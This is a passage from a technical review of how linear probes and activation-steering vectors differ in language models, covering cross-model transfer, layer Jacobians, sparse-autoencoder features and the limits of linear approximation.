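The evidence for that reading is weak. Nine of the 12 cases are inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker fixed beforehand. AUROC has a ceiling, so a probe can lose much of its separation between classes without losing much AUROC. When they measured separation in standard deviations instead, the probe kept 65% to 79% of it and led in only nine cases. The maps also explained less of the variation in the concept texts (13% to 47%) than in neutral ones (48% to 70%), which may affect a steering vector more than a probe. All 12 cases involve the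 same three models, so they are not independent.

The results comparing the two laws are much clearer. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering law to move probes into Gemma, the probes kept at most 17% of the target's AUROC above chance, and in one case fell slightly below chance. With the probe law, they kept 86% to 91% in the same four cases. When Gemma's mean difference was moved into LLaMA and Qwen, it had between −13% and 7% of the effect of those models' own vectors under the probe law, and 62% to 81% under the steering law. The steering law gave stronger steering in all 12 cases. These results directly support treating probes and displacements as different kinds of object.

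In two sentiment cases, the mean difference transferred to Gemma had cosines of −0.02 and −0.17 with Gemma's own, but still had 70% and 72% of its steering effect. Gemma's own mean difference consists mostly of components that have little to do with sentiment, so the two vectors can share the part useful for steering and differ in the rest.

### Steering toward "I don't know"

The mean difference had a smaller advantage for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and five random samples, and labeled the question "unknown" if none of the six was correct.

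They then separated two kinds of wrong answer. An error is uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeat it, and confident if at least four do. The table shows how much steering toward "unknown" raised the share of questions the model declined to answer, in percentage points, with the side effect held equal across directions.

| | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
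| Probe, uncertain errors | +32 | +28 | +18 |
| Random direction, uncertain errors | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Mean difference, confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Mean difference, correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |

The probe steered as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma and worse only in LLaMA. The best probe for this concept lay between 3τ and 32τ, so it was already closer to the mean difference than the truthfulness probes were. The labels also narrow the concept, because the model declined to answer between 68% and 92% of the "unknown" questions anyway. Δμ therefore mostly separates questions that a model would decline from those it would get right.

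Steering rarely corrected wrong answers. On questions that a model got wrong but had answered correctly in at least one sample, steering with the mean difference corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of answers, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random direction. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model.

Sadeghi and Becker also combined the two vectors by steering with the mean difference only on questions that the probe had flagged as unknown. Compared with steering without the probe, this kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors in LLaMA and lost a third as many correct answers. In Qwen it kept 84% of the gain and lost 29% as many. Only Qwen met the standard set in advance, which was to keep 80% of the gain while losing at most half as many correct answers. In Gemma, steering lost five correct answers without the probe and four with it, too few to compare.

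Transfer between models followed the same pattern as for the other two concepts. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of the target's AUROC above chance, and transferred mean differences kept 30% to 79% of the gain on uncertain errors.

### When the two directions nearly coincide

The choice of vector sometimes makes little difference. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*) steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B toward honesty and compassion under system prompts that demanded the opposite. They used the weights of a logistic regression, a direction they note is closely aligned with the mean difference at every layer for both traits. In Llama, adding this direction or using either of two more selective variants brought honesty to between 62 and 77 on a 100-point scale, with coherence of 87 to 89. Because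 the two directions were so similar, this result is evidence for either of them.

The probe's training data may explain its alignment with the mean difference. The probe was trained on 50 scenarios, each with one honest and one dishonest response, with activations averaged over each response. With so few points in a space of thousands of dimensions, their deviations from their class centres tend to be nearly perpendicular to one another.

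If the deviations were all equally long and perpendicular to one another and to the two centres, swapping two examples of the same class would be a reflection that leaves the data set unchanged. A logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has only one solution, so the reflection must leave that solution unchanged too. The solution therefore gives every example in a class the same weight, which makes it a multiple of the mean difference. Real activations share common directions of variation, so this can hold only roughly. Sadeghi and Becker used thousands of answers or 1,000 reviews and found cosines of 0.25 to 0.46.

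### When neither direction steers

In Kirin (2026), *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, neither direction steered the model successfully. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning predicted whether its answer to a logic puzzle would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758. When the model had given both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time.

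Kirin then tested seven ways of steering the model to answer correctly more often. These included adding the probe's weights, adding the difference between the average states of successful and unsuccessful answers, following the gradient of a probe's score, and training three small adapters to find a direction. None consistently raised the success rate on new questions, although the interventions changed the output and stronger ones changed it more. One adapter's reward rose during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size.

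These tests are small, cover a single family of models, and used directions from older probes rather than the one with an AUROC of 0.758, so they are weak evidence that steering toward correctness is impossible. But the result resembles what Sadeghi and Becker found with "unknown", where steering made a model decline to answer and rarely supplied the right answer. A later layer can take a word's sex or a review's tone from the activation and express it directly, but to be correct the model must have worked out the answer, and no fixed vector contains the answer to every question.

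EleutherAI's worst-case theorem is consistent with this failure because it applies only to concepts the model uses. If the model does not use information about how likely it is to be right, the theorem gives no guarantee.

### How much of this does the theory predict?

According to the theory of filters and patterns, if the discriminant's pattern, Δμ, is also the displacement that changes the concept, detection should work best near the discriminant and steering should work best along Δμ. The truthfulness results fit this prediction closely, as do the sentiment results in LLaMA and Gemma when the texts match.

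A smaller result from Bajwa and Poesio fits the worst-case theorem, under which only Δμ is safe from pushing a concept backward. On a deception test, the logistic-regression direction pushed backward while Δμ pushed forward. Δμ also pushed backward on one measure of sycophancy, but at a strength that had already damaged the text, where a linear argument is weak.

The reasoning behind dual steering explains why an intermediate direction sometimes wins, which neither earlier argument does. Suppose a small displacement v changes the behaviour by gᵀv and produces a KL divergence of ½vᵀFv on neutral text, where g is the gradient of the behavioural measure and F is a positive definite matrix that depends on how the rest of the model responds. For a fixed KL divergence, the most effective displacement is a multiple of F⁻¹g, by the same Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as before. Δμ is therefore the best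 choice only when FΔμ is parallel to g, and nothing in the labeled data guarantees that.

The earlier example with two-entry activations, where Δμ was (1, 0) and the best probe was (1, −0.8), shows how much the result depends on F. Suppose the behaviour responds only to the first entry, so g = (1, 0). If the two entries disturb the output independently, F is the identity. We compare this with an F that has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. The table gives each direction's effect relative to that of the mean difference, at the same side effect.

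| Direction | F is the identity | F has off-diagonal 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Intermediate (1, −0.4) | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| Best probe (1, −0.8) | 0.78 | 1.09 |

The left column resembles the truthfulness results, where steering gets weaker as the direction moves toward the probe. The right column resembles the sentiment results with the original texts, where the probe steers as well as the mean difference and an intermediate direction steers better than either. The activations, labels and probe are identical in the two columns. Both patterns are therefore consistent with the theory, but we can't predict which one a given concept will show without measuring F and g.

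Im and Li, Fan and colleagues, Bajwa and Poesio, Herbster and colleagues, and Kirin all added probe weights without converting them. Sadeghi and Becker cite the causal inner product but state that they work in the ordinary geometry of the activations. None of these studies used dual steering either. A practical reason is that both conversion and dual steering need unembedding vectors or an output distribution, and a middle layer has neither of its own.

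The experiments therefore do not count against the duality. Adding a probe directly to the activations often steers poorly, as expected, since a probe is a function on activations and not a displacement. The experiments also indirectly support one of the four conversions, multiplying by the activation covariance, because this turns a Fisher discriminant into the mean difference, which steered well.

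It is still unknown whether a conversion based on the model's output would do better. Sadeghi and Becker's design, which already compares directions at the same KL divergence, could test this by adding the direction F⁻¹w for a probe w. A poor result could mean either that the conversion doesn't help or that the probe was the wrong input. F⁻¹ gives the best displacement when applied to g, the gradient of the model's own response, and a probe that detects a concept through its correlates may be far from g.

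## Does the duality hold inside the network, before the last layer?

It does to a first approximation, but only for small pushes and for one text at a time. Let h be the activation at one of the earlier layers, where most steering happens. The remaining layers compute the context embedding λ from h, and when one adds a small vector δ to h, they return

λ(h + δ) ≈ λ(h) + Jδ.

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of λ with respect to h. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th entry of λ changes with the j-th entry of h.

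### How probes and steering vectors travel between layers

A vector δ added at the earlier layer arrives at the last layer as Jδ. A probe travels the other way. The score that γ̄_W gives to the new context embedding is

γ̄_Wᵀλ(h + δ) ≈ γ̄_Wᵀλ(h) + (Jᵀγ̄_W)ᵀδ,

so the last-layer probe γ̄_W acts on changes in h like a probe with weights Jᵀγ̄_W. By the measurement theorem, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are α times this score, which makes αJᵀγ̄_W their gradient with respect to h. *CoRect* (2026) derives the same gradient for the logit of a single word with vector w. It then argues for aligning the added vector with w itself, which gives the largest effect for a given length only where Jᵀw and w point the same way.

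These rules have the same form as those for a change of coordinates, with J in place of A⁻ᵀ, the matrix that acted on activations. Unlike A⁻ᵀ, which always has an inverse, J may send some nonzero displacements to zero. So we can always carry a steering vector forward and a probe backward, but not always the reverse.

The lemma's two conditions become (Jᵀγ̄_W)ᵀδ > 0 and (Jᵀγ̄_Z)ᵀδ = 0 for every separable Z. Any δ for which Jδ is a positive multiple of λ̄_W meets them, so the intervention theorem still holds to first order. But the effect of the intervention now depends on the text, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" shift by αγ̄_WᵀJδ and J differs from text to text.

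Steering results should therefore be uneven. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that the effect of steering varies across prompts and is unreliable for many behaviours. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, point out that even steering vectors with nearly the same direction can have different outcomes, and attribute this to the mix of overlapping concepts in each prompt. A Jacobian that varies between prompts would produce the same pattern even if no concepts overlapped.

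Averaging J gives a probe that is useful for many texts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages J at each layer over a thousand prompts and over the effects on the current and all later word positions. For each word y, the averaged Jacobian J̄ gives a vector J̄ᵀγ(y), which is the word's unembedding vector carried back to that layer. The paper uses these vectors on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to list the words that an intermediate activation makes the model more likely to produce. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding vectors directly to earlier activations, as if J were the identity. Even with the averaged Jacobian, the results are mostly noise in about the first third of the model.

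The same paper also swaps activations' coordinates along two such vectors, leaving the perpendicular part unchanged. This moves each activation by a combination of the two probes, so the edit relies on the ordinary dot product, as plain addition does.

J can be far from the identity. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning at different layers of a model. The shift caused by an early vector was, a few layers later, nearly orthogonal to the vector trained for that later layer. The paper interprets this as a sign of different mechanisms at different layers. That may explain part of the result, so the result may not come entirely from the network rotating a single direction.

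### The conversion at an earlier layer

The formula Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W gives a displacement of λ, but steering at an earlier layer requires a displacement of h. In a real model, h and λ usually have the same number of entries, so code that adds the λ displacement to h will run without an error.

Suppose the four-word model has an earlier layer whose activation has three entries, and J has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The probe for male⇒female, (1, 0), becomes (1, 1, 0) at the earlier layer. The probe for English⇒French, (0.8, 0.6), becomes (0.8, 1.4, 0). The table shows how adding various vectors to h changes the log-odds.

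| Vector added at the earlier layer | "queen" against "king" | "roi" against "king" |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer steering vector, (1, −1.33, 0) | −0.33 | −1.07 |
| Carried-back probe, (1, 1, 0) | +2 | +2.2 |
| Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the carried-back probe, (−1.33, 12.89, 0) | +11.56 | +16.98 |
| Vector that arrives as λ̄_W, (2.33, −1.33, 0) | +1 | 0 |

The steering vector that was exactly right at the last layer makes the model's output more male when applied at an earlier layer. The carried-back probe raises "queen", as any nonzero gradient will, but it raises "roi" even more. Applying the vocabulary covariance to the carried-back probe increases the side effect from 1.1 to 1.47 per unit of the intended effect.

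The right conversion follows from the argument about disturbing the vocabulary least. A displacement δ changes the logits with variance δᵀJᵀCov(γ)Jδ, so the least disruptive vector for a given effect is a multiple of

(JᵀCov(γ)J)⁻¹Jᵀγ̄_W.

When J has an inverse, this simplifies to J⁻¹Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, the vector that J maps to λ̄_W. In *FishBack*, Wang and colleagues compute the matrix JᵀCov(γ | λ)J, where Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance at the current probabilities. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) use an inner product of the same form in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They call it a pullback because it applies a measure of distance between outputs to the activations that produce them.

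In the toy model the matrix has no inverse, because the third entry of h has no effect. Wurgaft and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to make such matrices invertible. The resulting vector depends on the coordinates again, but it always has the form Jᵀu for some u, so it contains no component that J sends to zero. A mean difference or a trained probe can contain such a component.

### Readable but inert

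Suppose the third entry of h is 1 when the text is about a woman and −1 when it is about a man, because an earlier layer recorded the pronouns. The probe (0, 0, 1) then detects sex perfectly, but adding it to h has no effect, since Jδ = 0. The mean difference has a 2 in that entry, which makes the vector longer without changing its effect.

Real layers have room for many such directions. *Activation Flow* (2026) looks for one vector that, added to the activations of k prompts, gives each prompt a chosen set of q logits. In a layer of width d, the displacements that change none of these logits to first order form a space of d − qk dimensions. With a width of 4,096, 100 prompts and four logits per prompt, this space has 3,696 dimensions.

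Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, compared two ways of reading a concept with the results of steering it. The main tests used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and five families of prompts with one-word answers, such as the next day in a list of weekdays. At each layer, Billa trained a logistic-regression probe, measured how often the logit lens gave the right answer, and steered by adding the difference in mean activations between prompts with a chosen answer and the rest.

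The probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer in all five families. The logit lens was never correct in layers 0 to 15 and improved sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering worked at the same layers as the logit lens. At the middle layer, adding the mean difference raised the probability of the chosen answer by at most 0.006. The next table gives this increase at layers picked in three ways, for the three families that had enough prompts to test all three ways.

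| Family | Best layer, found by trying all | Layer where the logit lens is most accurate | Layer where the probe is most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 |

Steering at the layer chosen using the probe was useless for sequences but nearly as good as steering at the best layer for arithmetic. The logit-lens column leaves out the last layer, where steering did almost nothing. Otherwise, that layer would have been the one chosen using the lens for geography.

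Billa also built 25 families with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" and "Asia". A family's highest logit-lens accuracy predicted how strongly it could be steered, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from families that the lens cannot read at all, which cannot be steered either. Among families with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

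Billa explains the result by scoring the steering vector against the unembedding vectors. Steering should work if the target word scores high. This treats J as the identity, which is more plausible near the end of the network than at its start. This explanation accounts for one exception, even⇒odd, where the lens was right 27% of the time but more than 13,000 other vocabulary entries scored higher than "odd" on the steering vector.

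The explanation for he⇒she is less convincing. Billa reports a rise of only 0.012 and attributes this to "she" starting at a probability of about 0.4, but that leaves room for a far larger rise. Billa also reports a maximum rise of 0.151 for he⇒she in the list of families.

A result of zero in the early layers doesn't prove that Jδ is zero there, because Billa measured changes in probability, and a very unlikely word can gain a lot in log-odds with almost no gain in probability. The tests also concern single factual answers, whereas Sadeghi and Becker steered truthfulness and sentiment less than halfway through their models.

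### Speech models, and a case for readability

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, looked for the same link in three speech-recognition models. They asked whether a model makes fewer errors for one group of speakers when its activations are pushed toward those of a group it transcribes better.

In Whisper, the accuracy of a probe for the speaker's sex had a rank correlation of 0.004 with the benefit of steering at the same layer. The probe was most accurate at layer 9, and steering helped most at layer 23. HuBERT was an exception for age, with a correlation of 0.64 for mean differences, where the best layers were 13 and 12, and 0.51 for probe directions on a second collection of recordings.

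The near-zero correlation is weak evidence on its own, because steering never reduced the error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points in the 22 follow-up runs. A ranking of layers by such small gains is mostly noise. The runs also measured the effect of steering by counting wrong words, and a model might represent a speaker's sex faithfully without using it to choose words.

Their measurements at later layers are more informative. In Wav2Vec2, they added a male⇒female probe direction at layer 4, and the share of men's recordings that a probe at the next layer classified as female rose from 8.09% to 99.87%. The later layers removed nearly all of this change, and by the last encoder layer the share was 40.56%, compared with 39.67% without steering. Word errors rose slightly. In a Whisper run the change lasted, with 96.53% classified as the target sex at the last encoder layer compared with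 5.13% without steering, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 points.

The type mismatch also affects the vectors that Bourrel and colleagues built. They trained each probe on activations divided entrywise by their standard deviations σ, then divided the probe's weights by σ to return to the original units. This is correct for a probe, but a displacement has to be multiplied by σ, so the vector they added differs from the converted displacement by a factor of σ² in each entry.

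Readability can still help predict the effect of steering if it is measured differently. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) divided the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the two classes. Over 38 datasets and six models, this ratio correlated with the effect of steering at 0.69 to 0.82, and at 0.74 across all models after they controlled for the layer. Braun likewise found that steering is more reliable for behaviours whose two classes are well separated along the mean difference.

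These measures are stricter than probe accuracy. A probe can succeed by cancelling noise, as in the example with weights (1, −0.8), while the ratio is high only if the mean difference is large compared with the noise. Some of the correlation may reflect length, because a longer mean difference raises the ratio and also steers more strongly when added at its natural length. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their evidence is correlational.

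### Reading and writing directions in sparse autoencoders

For every feature, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector, which acts as a probe, and a decoder vector, which is a direction to add. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with the encoder vector, and the feature becomes active if the result is high enough. The decoder multiplies the feature's activity by the decoder vector and adds the product to its reconstruction of the activation. Researchers usually steer by raising a feature's activity, which adds a multiple of the decoder vector to the activation.

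A displacement of the right type is not enough, because its effect depends on how the later layers transform it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sort features by this effect. They use the logit lens to list the 20 vocabulary entries that a feature's decoder vector promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure how much the probability of the highest-ranked entry on the list rises, weighted by its rank.

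They scored 100 features per layer in two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both. The contrast is between different features rather than between the encoder and decoder of one feature, so it is only loosely parallel to the two directions of a concept.

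One feature at layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Steering with it moderately had no useful effect, and steering with it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The decoder vector (δ) favours "primary" when read directly, but after the later layers have processed it (Jδ), it favours "school". A feature at layer 22 has an output score of 0.81 and favours "hair", and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

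Selecting features by output score improved steering on AxBench. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is true relative to AxBench's published figures, but relative to their own unfiltered runs it is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31.

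*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour are not the best ones to steer with. However, it reports that features similar to the probing direction steer about equally well, so a probe can still help find candidates.

### Where the linear approximation fails

The approximation λ(h) + Jδ leaves out terms that grow with the square of δ's length, as *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes for its own steering formulas. Doubling a small δ doubles the intended effect, Jδ, but roughly quadruples the error.

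At very large strengths the behaviour is simple again, though useless. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the last layer's activation, before the final normalisation, as

h + αv + R(α),

where v is the steering vector, α its strength and R(α) the combined response of the later layers. Normalisation inside those layers keeps R(α) bounded however large α becomes, so αv eventually outweighs everything else. The final normalisation then removes the length, and the logits approach those of v alone, whatever the text was. With the "hair" feature, a very strong push did make the model write "hair" over and over.

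For intermediate steering strengths, one can recompute the Jacobian as the activations move. *Activation Flow* moves them in small steps, each the shortest one that produces the required change in the logits, so the activations follow a curve. Dual steering recomputes its covariance for the same reason.

A different problem arises when no single direction represents the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations at layer 28 for each answer. The seven averages lie in order around a loop, so the steps from each day to the next add up to zero. The average step, which would normally be the steering vector for "one day later", is therefore the zero vector. This would be true even if J were the same everywhere.

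One experiment compared two routes between the average activations for two days of the week: a straight line and a smooth curve fitted through all seven averages. It replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along each route and recorded the output. Along the curve, the probability moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some tasks unrelated words became more likely than any of the intended answers near the midpoint.

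Over weekdays, months, letters and ages, steering along the straight line produced outputs that were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's ordinary outputs as those produced by steering along the curve. Both routes end at the same point, so the difference matters mainly when steering only part of the way. Fitting the curve also requires knowing the concept's values in advance.

Wurgaft and colleagues then chose a path through the model's ordinary output distributions and searched for activations that would produce it. The activation paths they found followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. Steering with an inner product taken from the outputs was therefore similar to steering along a curve taken only from the activations, though the match for ages was loose.
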